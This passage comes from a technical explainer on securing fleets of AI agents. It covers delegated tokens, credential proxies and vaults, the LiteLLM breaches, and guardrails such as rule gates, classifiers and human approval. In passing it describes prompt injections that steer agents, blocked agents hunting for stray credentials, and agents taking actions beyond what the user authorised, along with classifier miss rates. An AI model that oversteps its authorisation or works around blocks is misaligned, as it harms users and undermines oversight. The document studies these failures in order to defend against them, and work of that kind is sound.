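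This works only if the sub-agent never receives the original credential. The issuer also doesn't learn that the sub-agent exists. According to Biscuit's documentation, the format bases access on the rights in the credential instead of the holder's identity, and is not meant for authentication. To identify which agent acted, a platform therefore needs workload identity as well.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar format for agents. It lists the tools an agent may call and restricts their arguments. A later version can also limit how far a chain of agents extends. The format is an individual's proposal to the IETF, and Red Hat calls Biscuit's adoption "early", so most fleets will probably use token exchange for now.

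### Four hard cases

A nightly agent that updates software libraries runs with no user present. Kasselman and colleagues have such an agent authenticate with its workload identity and obtain an access token in its own name. No user's permissions then limit the agent's, so the operator has to keep them small from the start. Alternatively, the person who schedules the job can authorise the agent to keep acting on their behalf. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a renewable credential that works after the user's original one has expired. That suits a personal job, such as a morning summary of one's e-mail. It would be a mistake for the library updates, which might stop when the employee who scheduled them changes department or, worse, continue with her old permissions.

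An agent that serves several users can leak data between them, because what it reads for one user stays in its context. Suppose an agent with access to payroll answers questions in a team's chat channel. It looks up salaries for Maya, who may see them, and then Ben, who may not, asks about them. The agent can answer from its context without a tool call, so the payroll service never checks Ben's permissions. The safest arrangement is a separate session for each user. In a shared conversation, the platform can limit the agent to the permissions shared by everyone who can read its answers, although in a large channel this may leave it with almost none. Booth and colleagues raise the further difficulty of judging how sensitive data is once an agent has combined it from several sources.

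When agents call sub-agents in a chain, each token exchange can nest the previous agent inside the `act` entry. The sub-agent's access token then has Maya in `sub`, the sub-agent in `act`, and the coding agent nested inside `act`. But under the rules of token exchange, a service must ignore earlier agents when deciding on access. Suppose the sub-agent is a general search agent whose permissions include payroll. A service that intersects Maya's permissions with the sub-agent's would find payroll in both sets and allow the request, even though the coding agent had no access to payroll. To prevent this, the authorization server must carry the narrower `scope` forward at each exchange, so that a new access token never allows more than the previous one.

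Finally, suppose the coding agent reads a bug report that contains a prompt injection, and adds a harmful line to repository A as a result. Every identity check passes, because it is the right agent, Maya authorised it, and writing to A is within the intersection. The checks can't establish whether Maya wanted this change. As one reader commented under NIST's post, permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". The checks still help, because the agent can't reach payroll and the log shows which agent to investigate.

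Asking Maya to approve the change might catch it. Kasselman and colleagues say her approval must go through the authorization server, because a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them without thinking.

### Agent registries

An identity document can show that a program is the coding agent, but not who is responsible for it or whether it should still exist. An agent registry records this, so each entry needs at least an owner, a purpose, the agent's permissions and an expiry date.

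If the example fleet registered every session, it would add 3.65 million entries a year. One entry for each kind of agent is more manageable, provided the session logs refer to it. People forget to update registries, so it helps to connect the registry to the identity issuer, so that an agent without a current entry gets no identity document and can't obtain access tokens. If the owner lets the entry expire, the agent stops, so the platform should send a warning well beforehand.

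Few organisations seem to have got this far. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21 per cent had a real-time registry of their agents, 32 per cent had records that were not real-time, 32 per cent planned to build a registry within a year, 8 per cent had none and 9 per cent were unsure. Only 28 per cent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all environments. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports a sample of 285 IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey in September and October 2025.

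Later surveys are no more encouraging. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported in April that 82 per cent of organisations had unknown agents running, and that 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents. Aembit's *Agent Identity Report* found that 68 per cent could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's, and 9 per cent said that their identity team managed agents' access. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* adds that 49 per cent manage the risk by disabling identities or revoking credentials, which affects every agent on a shared account.

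Companies that sell identity products sponsored or helped to run all three surveys, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the registry figure is close to the one from IBM's research on AI inventories.

### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

Kasselman and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Amazon and Okta, argue that an agent is a workload like any other, and that existing standards cover most of what it needs. Their draft combines those standards and defines no new protocol. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted it as a starting point, but it was not yet an agreed standard. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) takes the same approach, combining SPIFFE with token exchange. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* calls the problem an "assembly gap" and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' programs log in with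 workload identities instead of API keys.

NIST also regards existing standards as the foundation, but its practical guidance is still to come. Its concept paper of February 2026 drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and was still asking for more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new term for AI.)

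On the other side, NHI Mgmt Group's *AIMS and agent identity* argues that identity systems designed for human sessions and unchanging services don't fit programs that delegate and reconsider as they run. Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, went further in a comment on NIST's post, arguing that anyone who trusts an agent also has to trust the operators, keys and policy systems of the organisation behind it, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. It proposes a new foundation that would make the dependencies verifiable.

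Both sides have products to sell, but the critics are right that agents are less predictable than ordinary services. A new identity format wouldn't make them more predictable, because no identity document can specify what a model will do next.

The more pressing gaps are in delegation, and supporters of the existing standards acknowledge some of them. Kasselman and colleagues say that the current approval protocol fits poorly when an agent needs permission mid-task. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in a field called `client_id`, while token exchange uses `act`. McGuinness would use `client_id` for the software's registration and `act` for whoever is acting. Until services agree on which field identifies the agent, two of them could read the same access token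 and record different agents.

Workload identity and OAuth seem sufficient for agents running on one organisation's own infrastructure, and these gaps are a poor reason to keep a shared account. The case for something new is stronger when agents come from outside. NIST says that a business dealing with consumers' agents has little or no control over their identity, and may struggle to tell an agent from a person if both use the same login.

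## Secrets: letting agents use credentials they never hold

Many services don't accept workload identity and still require a password or a fixed API key, so a fleet has to keep some secrets, meaning credentials that work for whoever holds them. The easiest way to give an agent a secret is to put it in an environment variable, a named setting that programs in the sandbox can look up. Any code the agent runs can then read the secret, including a package the agent just installed from the internet.

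A key can also leak without an attacker. An agent investigating a failed login may print its environment variables, and the output goes into the session log and the prompt. If that happens on the tenth tool call of a session in the example fleet, the harness sends the key to the model provider about 40 times before the session ends. An agent that commits the key in a configuration file leaves it in the repository's history even if someone later deletes the file. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, adds that an agent may hand over a key when asking for help with its task.

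Anthropic's original single-container design exposed credentials to prompt injection, and Anthropic notes that an attacker who stole them could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower credentials would have limited the damage, but relying on them means guessing what a model can't do with limited access, and models keep improving. Anthropic instead moved the credentials out of the sandbox.

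### Four ways to supply a credential

If an attacker gains full control of one sandbox through a prompt injection or a harmful package, the damage depends on what they can copy out and what they can do while the session is still running.

| Arrangement | What the attacker can take away | What the attacker can do during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in the sandbox | The key, usable from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it | Anything the key permits |
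| Short-lived access token in the sandbox | The access token, usable from anywhere for the minutes it has left | Anything it permits, and perhaps request another |
| Credential built into a resource at set-up | Nothing if a proxy outside adds the credential, otherwise the credential | Use that one resource, such as a repository |
| Proxy that adds the credential to approved requests | A placeholder that no service accepts | Make any request the proxy's policy approves |

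Anthropic's customers can attach a code repository to a session along with an access token for it. The platform copies the code into the sandbox and sets up Git, the system that tracks changes to code, so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. If this setup stored the token in Git's settings in the sandbox, any program there could read it. According to *Managed Agents*, a third-party copy of Anthropic's instructions, the token never enters the sandbox, and a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it to requests after they leave. By default, LangChain's platform instead exposes the GitHub access token in the sandbox as an environment variable.

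For other services, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault, a store that holds one end user's credentials. Its values are write-only, so a program can store or replace a secret but can't read it back. When the agent calls an MCP server, a proxy fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call, so neither the agent nor the harness receives it. For command-line tools, the sandbox gets a placeholder, and a proxy swaps it for the real secret as the request leaves. OpenAI's vaults do the same. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a version for Google's agents in which the placeholder is the word "dummy".

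### One request through the proxy

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a programmable proxy that runs outside the sandbox but on the same machine. Suppose Maya's coding agent needs to comment on a bug report in repository A, which is on GitHub. With a proxy like Cloudflare's and a placeholder like Anthropic's, the request goes through these steps:

1. When the platform creates the sandbox, it sets the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a placeholder.
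2. A command in the sandbox prepares the comment and puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, where GitHub expects an access token.
3. The sandbox's network passes the request to the proxy. HTTPS encryption would normally hide the contents, so the sandbox trusts a certificate authority that the platform created for it alone, which lets the proxy decrypt the request.
4. The proxy identifies the sandbox from the connection, not from anything in the request, and finds that it belongs to Maya's session.
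5. It checks the policy, which lets this session post comments in repository A.
6. It fetches the session's GitHub credential from the vault.
7. It replaces the placeholder and sends the request to GitHub over a new encrypted connection.
8. It returns GitHub's answer to the sandbox and writes a log entry like this one:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T10:42:07Z",
  "session": "s-48213",
  "agent": "coding-agent",
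  "user": "maya",
  "target": "api.github.com",
  "action": "POST repo-a/issues/17/comments",
  "decision": "approved",
  "approver": "auto",
  "credential": "github-repo-a"
}
```

The entry names the credential but doesn't contain it. Most of these fields also appear in the log format that Hartman (2026) proposes in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*. A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that decides whether an agent may use a credential, and then either issues a short-lived one or makes the call itself. In Hartman's design, the broker stops issuing credentials whenever it can't write to the log. The agent also has to give a reason for each request, for investigators to read. The broker ignores this reason when deciding, because a compromised agent could write a persuasive one.

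The log should also record refused requests. In a tutorial from NVIDIA, a sandbox proxy lets a coding agent read from GitHub but blocks its attempt to write. The agent can find the log entry and report that a network policy blocked the push, so nobody replaces a working credential.

OpenAI keeps one list of hosts the sandbox may connect to and another of hosts that may receive the secret. The coding agent, for example, needs to reach a package index, but the index doesn't need Maya's GitHub credential. If a program sends the placeholder to a host that isn't on the secret's list, Anthropic's proxy leaves it unchanged, so the recipient gets a useless string. Customers can also leave a secret unrestricted, but Anthropic warns that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where it can be sent.

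Another setting controls which parts of the request the proxy changes. By default, Anthropic's proxy replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body. Anthropic calls the headers-only setting narrower, since the body often contains material the agent is working with. In the example, if the agent pasted the placeholder into its comment, a proxy that also changed the body would publish the real key in the bug report.

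### What an agent can do without the secret

An attacker inside the sandbox can use a credential without stealing it, because the proxy adds it to every request that passes the policy. If the policy lets the coding agent close one bug report, a prompt injection can get the agent to close all of them. Posta's claim that with a proxy, "nothing on the agent's side of that connection is worth stealing" is roughly true of the credential, but it doesn't rule out this kind of misuse.

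The policy therefore needs to be narrower than a list of hosts. Cloudflare's proxy can enforce rules that the service itself doesn't offer, such as allowing only read requests, and it can change them during a session. For instance, the platform can allow GitHub and a package index while it installs dependencies, then cut off the network before the agent starts work.

A list of allowed hosts is also too broad to prevent leaks of private data. Because GitHub hosts public and private repositories at the same address, the agent could post private code in a public bug report. A rule that limits the agent to repository A prevents this, unless repository A is public.

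Secrets can also enter the sandbox through responses, because Anthropic's replacement works only on outgoing requests. If a program uses the key to log in and the service returns a session credential, the program receives that credential in readable form. A service that repeats request headers in its error messages would return the key itself.

Finally, an agent may find credentials outside the broker's control that someone left in a repository, a wiki or an old log. Hartman also mentions configuration files and the memory of other programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns that blocked agents often look for another way, so the risk is probably highest when an agent lacks access that its task requires. A platform team can scan each repository for secrets before copying it into a sandbox. Hartman suggests planting canary credentials, which have no legitimate use and trigger an alert when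 anyone tries one. Hartman also suggests comparing the broker's log with each service's log, because a call that appears only in the service's log must have used a credential from somewhere else.

### Requests that a proxy can't handle

Replacing a placeholder with the real secret works only if the program sends the placeholder unchanged. Many of Amazon's cloud services require a signature calculated from the secret, and a program that calculates it from the placeholder produces an invalid signature. Some programs also check a key's format at startup and reject the placeholder.

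OpenAI's proxy supplies secrets only over HTTPS on two network ports, which excludes ordinary database connections and SSH. Anthropic likewise accepts only HTTPS addresses for attached repositories. Decryption also breaks programs that have a built-in list of certificate authorities, because they don't trust the one the platform created.

For signatures, OpenAI advises customers to keep the credential in their own application and offer the operation to the agent as a tool. The same approach works for a database. The agent submits a query, and a tool outside the sandbox logs in with the password, runs the query and returns the rows. Writing such a tool takes longer than listing a host, but the tool can also reject queries that the agent has no reason to run. For services that exchange a key for a session credential, Anthropic tells customers to make the exchange themselves and store the result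 in the vault.

If none of this is practical, the agent needs a credential in the sandbox, and it should be a short-lived one.

### How much a short lifetime helps

A 30-day key lasts 43,200 minutes, 2,880 times as long as a 15-minute access token. If each is stolen at a random moment, the thief has half its lifetime left on average, so the ratio stays the same.

This comparison assumes that nobody notices the theft. Otherwise,

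usable time = the smaller of (time left before expiry) and (time to detect the theft and revoke the credential).

If a team detects the theft of a key and revokes it within two hours, the thief can use it for at most 8 times as long as a newly issued 15-minute access token. A short lifetime therefore helps most where detection is slow or absent.

The arithmetic also leaves out what an attacker can do in 15 minutes. An agent in the example fleet makes about 11 tool calls in that time, but a script sending ten requests a second makes 9,000. An attacker may need less than a minute to copy a small repository or create a second credential. A credential's permissions matter as much as its lifetime, since a 15-minute access token that can delete every repository is more dangerous than a 30-day key that can read one.

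Renewal weakens the protection further. The example fleet's sessions last a little over an hour, so each needs about five such access tokens in a row. If code in the sandbox can request the next token, an attacker who controls the sandbox can too, for as long as the session runs. The short lifetime then limits only how long the attacker can use a stolen token elsewhere after the session ends.

### Binding an access token to its holder

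DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is a standard that makes a copied access token useless by itself. The program requesting a token first creates a key pair and gives the public key to the issuer, which ties the token to that key. The program then uses the private key to sign a short statement about each request it makes, and the service checks the signature against the public key. Someone who has copied only the token can't produce the signature.

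This protection works only if the service checks the signature. Otherwise, anyone who has the access token can use it. Posta says that GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of OAuth access tokens for commercial services are not checked this way. A team could easily miss the problem, because legitimate requests succeed either way. To test for it, the team can send a request with the access token and no signature, which the service should refuse.

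Even if a service checks the agent's signature, an attacker who controls the sandbox can copy both the private key and the access token, or use them from inside the sandbox. The platform could keep the private key outside the sandbox and sign requests there, but that would require something very like a proxy. Hartman uses a proxy for services that don't support DPoP. The proxy checks the agent's signature itself and then adds the real credential.

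### The case for short-lived access tokens without a proxy

Hartman nevertheless recommends putting a short-lived access token in the sandbox as the main method, with the proxy as a fallback. His last resort is to give the agent a long-lived key and schedule its revocation. He discourages this because the key still works if the revocation fails.

He objects that a proxy adds a network hop to each call, has to understand the requests of every service behind it, can become a bottleneck, and stops all access if it fails. With short-lived access tokens, the broker only issues the credential, and the agent then calls the service directly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub all support this. Chalk's *Workload Identity Federation* describes sandboxes that exchange a workload identity for access to a company's own services, so no key is stored. A proxy of the kind described above also decrypts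 the traffic it handles, so anyone who takes it over can read the data as well as the credentials.

Posta thinks Hartman has the order backwards for most enterprises today. Few services check DPoP, and an attacker can still reuse an access token found in the sandbox. Posta's company and Cloudflare, which makes a similar argument, both sell gateways that work as proxies. But Cloudflare raises a good practical objection: many services don't accept workload identities, so the platform would have to build its own exchange service for them.

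Volume is a weak objection for the example fleet. Five access tokens for each of 10,000 sessions is 50,000 a day per service, or one every 1.7 seconds. If each of the 500,000 daily tool calls made one request that needed a secret, a proxy would handle about six a second. Running the proxy on the sandbox's own machine, as Cloudflare does, removes most of the delay. Failure is a stronger objection, because an outage at a central broker would cut off 400 to 500 running sessions at once. Hartman expects organisations under such pressure to be tempted to create undocumented bypasses, so he provides an official one that two people must authorise and that expires after 30 minutes by default.

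A platform team can choose a method for each service. Amazon's storage service suits a short-lived access token, because placeholder replacement doesn't work with its signed requests and Amazon can limit the token's access narrowly. A fixed API key with full control of an account belongs behind a proxy. A team can also combine the methods by having the proxy use short-lived access tokens. Posta describes a gateway that exchanges the agent's credential for one that the service accepts and adds it to the outgoing request, so neither the agent nor an attacker in its sandbox ever has the second credential.

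There is no agreed standard for any of this yet. Hartman's draft is an individual's proposal to the IETF. As of late August 2026, its only version was the one from March, which was set to expire on 30 September. Sweeney (2026), also acting as an individual, made a separate proposal in July, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

### The broker as a target

A broker protects each sandbox by storing everyone's secrets in one place. Posta acknowledges that his gateway's database is a high-value target because it holds each user's credentials for GitHub, Slack and other services. Hartman rates a compromise of the component that delivers credentials as critical.

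The usual example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway for model calls that often holds keys for several model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two harmful versions of its Python package on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms this and says that the package contained code to steal environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), written by the team that first reported the package to PyPI, independently confirms the attack.

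LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but it may have been longer. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, after the package accidentally crashed one of FutureSearch's systems. If PyPI acted on FutureSearch's report, the first version was available for over an hour.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, traces the attack to a compromised security scanner in the company's build system. The build did not pin the scanner to a known version, all build steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were long-lived secrets in environment variables. The scanner could therefore read the credentials, and the attackers used them to publish the package. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and brought in outside investigators.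 It also began separating the build steps and moving to short-lived publishing credentials.

Hartman uses this attack to show the danger of concentrating keys in a gateway. It partly does, but it is stronger evidence against keeping long-lived keys in environment variables. The harmful code took secrets from any machine that installed the package, including developers' laptops, while LiteLLM says its official gateway image was unaffected. In a sandbox that held only placeholders, the package would have found little worth stealing.

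In a second LiteLLM incident, in April, attackers targeted the secrets stored in gateways. A flaw in how the gateway checked its callers' keys let outsiders read its database without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists the affected versions as 1.81.16 up to, but not including, 1.83.7. That range includes 1.83.0, the clean release LiteLLM had issued after the March attack. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), citing the security company Sysdig, reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaw came about 36 hours after it was published in an advisory database, which left organisations little time to update their gateways. According to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, attackers reached tables that contained sensitive information. OffSeq's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability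 Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* adds that nobody had confirmed any misuse of the credentials.

Hartman's main defence is to split the broker into two parts. The first decides on requests and never handles credentials, while the second delivers credentials but acts only on signed decisions. An attacker who takes over the first part gets no keys directly, but could still approve requests. The second part fetches a secret only when it needs it and erases it from memory afterwards. Posta proposes encrypting the stored secrets under a master key kept in a separate service, and requiring separate authorisation for each decryption. Someone who copies the database, as in April, would then get only encrypted text. Neither measure protects a secret while it is in use, which Hartman accepts as unavoidable.

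### Rotation and revocation

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one, on a schedule or after a suspected leak. With a vault, the platform changes one entry instead of finding every copy of a key across sandboxes, although the change may not reach running sessions. Anthropic's service checks the vault periodically during a session and picks up the new secret without a restart. Anthropic also provides a separate call to replace a repository's access token mid-session. An OpenAI sandbox keeps the old secret until the session ends.

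A routine rotation therefore needs a period when both the old and new keys work. The team creates a new key at the service, stores it in the vault, and waits for sessions that use the old key to finish, which takes perhaps two hours for the example fleet. It then checks the service's log for any remaining use of the old key and revokes it. After a leak, the team has to revoke the old key at once and accept that some sessions will fail.

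OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential does not revoke it at the service that issued it or stop a running session. Someone with a copy can keep using it. Revocation can also take time to work, because some services cache an earlier decision to accept a credential. Hartman considers some delay inevitable when access tokens go directly to such services.

A team can measure that delay for each service with a test credential that has access to nothing important. The team saves a copy outside the platform, revokes the original at the issuer, and repeats a harmless request with the copy every few seconds until the service refuses it. It should also run the test from a live session, where the proxy may still be using an old secret. Only an explicit refusal counts, since a timeout doesn't show that the credential has stopped working. If the service still accepts the copy after 15 minutes,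 revocation is slower than letting a 15-minute access token expire.

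## Guardrails: checks that run before an action

The proxy that adds Maya's GitHub credential refuses requests outside its policy, which makes it a simple guardrail. A guardrail is a check that can block, change or hold an action before it takes effect. People also use the word for instructions, permissions and monitors, which behave differently when something goes wrong. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete the bookings table in a production database, the live one that customers depend on:

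| | What it is | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence in the prompt, such as "never delete production data" | It runs, if the model doesn't follow the sentence |
| Permission | What the database accepts from this account | It fails if the account can't delete tables, and otherwise runs |
| Guardrail | A check on the call before it reaches the database | It stops, or waits for someone to decide |
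| Monitor | A rule or model that examines the session | It runs, and someone gets an alert |

If an agent never needs to take an action, withholding the permission is a better safeguard than a guardrail, because an account that can't delete anything needs no rule about deletions. Guardrails are for actions that an agent needs only sometimes. A spending cap works the same way, by blocking the next model call once the limit is reached.

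Many teams rely on a rules file, a set of instructions kept in the repository for coding agents to read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file alongside a gate, a program with no model in it that blocked and logged forbidden requests to a mock service. With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked them all. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times.

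Because of an error in his script, Dhuri never ran the rules file without the gate in these experiments, so the study can't show how well the file works alone. It does show that a rules file can do harm, since two of the rules conflicted on these tasks and Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent.

### Where the check sits

A check in the harness has access to the whole conversation, so it can compare an action with what Maya asked for. But it may miss an action that takes an unfamiliar form. For example, if the agent can run shell commands, a rule on the harness's "delete database" tool won't stop a command that sends the same request directly to the database provider.

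A gateway for tool calls can apply one set of rules to every agent, whatever harness it uses. This works only if the sandbox's egress rules block every other route to the tools. A gateway also usually receives less of the conversation than the harness does, so its checks have less context.

The target service can check every caller, including a program using a stolen credential. It also has information about its own data, such as whether a disk belongs to production. It doesn't have access to the agent's task, so it can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one, but it can delay both.

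### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests a tool call's name and arguments against a policy and gives the same answer every time. Suppose the example fleet's agents reach databases through a tool called `run_sql`, which takes a database ID and a query. The gateway could apply this rule, using the first line that matches:

```
tool: run_sql
  env  = environment_of(database_id)
  stmt = parse(query)

  block  if env == "production" and stmt.type in [DROP, TRUNCATE]
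  hold   if env == "production" and stmt.type in [DELETE, UPDATE]
  allow  if stmt.type == SELECT
  allow  if env == "staging"
  block  otherwise
```

`DROP` removes whole tables, and `TRUNCATE` removes everything in them. A person must approve `DELETE FROM bookings WHERE id = 17` before it runs on production, but it runs immediately on staging, the copy that developers test on.

The function `environment_of` should look up the database in the platform's own inventory rather than rely on a label from the agent, because an agent that mistook production for staging would supply the wrong label. The rule parses the query because simply checking for the word "delete" would also block a harmless query that looks for that word in customers' messages. Even a `SELECT` can call a stored function that changes data, so the tool should run `SELECT` queries through a read-only account.

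Some policies depend on what happened earlier in the session. An e-mail to an outside address is usually harmless, but not if the agent has just read a stranger's document and then a confidential file. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, express this as a rule in Datalog, a language for logical queries:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
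```

The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside and depends on both untrusted and sensitive material. FORGE, the software that applies the rule, records every message, tool call and result, together with the earlier events that may have influenced it. An event is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted event. FORGE blocks the e-mail because it can trace it back to both documents, and it doesn't have to recognise the stranger's text as a prompt injection.

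### What rules cost in finished work

Researchers often test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the results of an agent's tools. Palumbo and colleagues compared four set-ups. In one, a simple filter used a model to decide which tools to permit, based on the user's request. Another used their own rules, which checked where each action and its arguments came from. A third, stricter policy blocked any consequential action once untrusted text had entered the context.

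*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a different model on the banking part of the benchmark. It compares its own fixed rules with a version of Progent in which a model writes new rules for every request.

| Study | Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| | Tool filter | 4.2% | 72.4% |
| | Rules on origin | 1.7% | 57.3% |
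| | Stricter policy | 1.5% | 32.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The simple filter gives most of the security and causes about a third as many unfinished tasks as the stricter approach. Going from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent lowers task success by another 15 points, which may be worthwhile for an agent that moves money but probably isn't for one that summarises documents. Yu and colleagues used only 16 banking tasks, so the difference in task success between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance.

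Rules can also improve an agent's work. In simulated airline customer service, where an agent has to follow the airline's policy to succeed, FORGE raised task success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. It returns the reason for each refusal, so the agent can correct itself and try again. The median check took under a millisecond.

NOMOS tries to derive the rules from an organisation's existing policy documents. A language model proposes rules, and ordinary code repairs or rejects the faulty ones. For the airline, 10 of the 79 proposed rules remained. One rejected rule had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on every tool, including the two that look up the user for authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step. Another faulty rule would have required the customer's confirmation to check a flight's status. With the remaining rules, violations fell from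 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the calls that changed something.

Some well-formed rules are still wrong. Yu and colleagues look for these by replaying new rules over transcripts of an unguarded agent. On a development task, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9 per cent of calls to the affected tool in successful sessions. A platform team with stored session logs can run the same test before switching on a rule.

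Rules are weakest where a harmful action resembles the user's task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports 18 attacks that got past rules restricting the types of action an agent can take. Fourteen of them got through because they used the same type of action as the user's task. NOMOS narrows this gap for payments by allowing them only to someone the user named or has paid before. But when a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in that bill, the rule blocked the real payment as well as the attacker's.

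### Classifiers

A classifier judges a call in context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail, a language model that compares the call with what the user asked for. Fixed lists first allow tools that can't change anything and edits to project files, which developers can undo through version control. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

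The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs towards blocking, and a slower check reasons at length about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. An instruction injected into a web page therefore doesn't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

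Anthropic measured it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the request | 52 | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the check would block about 2,000 of the example fleet's harmless calls every day, or one for every five sessions. That is tolerable because the agent is told why the call was blocked and can usually find another way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, the session goes to a person, or ends if it is running unattended.

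The 17 per cent is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly took something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared repository.

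Anthropic has since improved the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Another outside company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the attacks worked only 0.09 per cent of the time on Anthropic's latest models without the classifier.

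BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of an independent stress test, reports a much worse figure. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, or 81 per cent, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The testers deliberately made the requests ambiguous, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work. It does suggest that the classifier's main test, whether the user asked for the action, often fails when the request is vague.

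According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, but sessions started by other programs, such as a fleet's platform, begin in manual mode. The platform team therefore has to choose the mode itself.

### Human approval

A platform that requires human approval holds an action until someone allows or refuses it. People nearly always allow it. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and later reported 97 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless.

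Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

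Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and developers may be more careful with data they are responsible for. These caveats are less likely to explain the decline over a session.

Suppose 2 per cent of the example fleet's tool calls need approval, and each decision takes 30 seconds:

500,000 × 0.02 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours a day.

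Reviewing 10,000 held calls a day is full-time work for more than ten people. If ten of those calls were dangerous and the reviewers did as well as the testers, they would stop one or two of the ten.

If only 100 calls a day were held instead, one person could spend five minutes reviewing each in a working day of about 8 hours. People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval and 3 per cent of individual actions.

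Approval is therefore best kept for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to undo, such as deleting customer records or making a large payment. The platform can let other actions run without approval and rely on the log.

The reviewer should see the exact call, including its arguments, and the approval should cover only that call. Typing "DELETE" to confirm makes a person pause, but an agent can type it too, so it isn't secure approval.

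### Making actions easier to undo

A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. For a `DELETE`, the database tool can run the query in a transaction, count the affected rows and roll the transaction back. If Maya asked the agent to remove one test customer and the count is 41,200, the tool can refuse without involving anyone. The result of a dry run is also more useful to a reviewer than the command.

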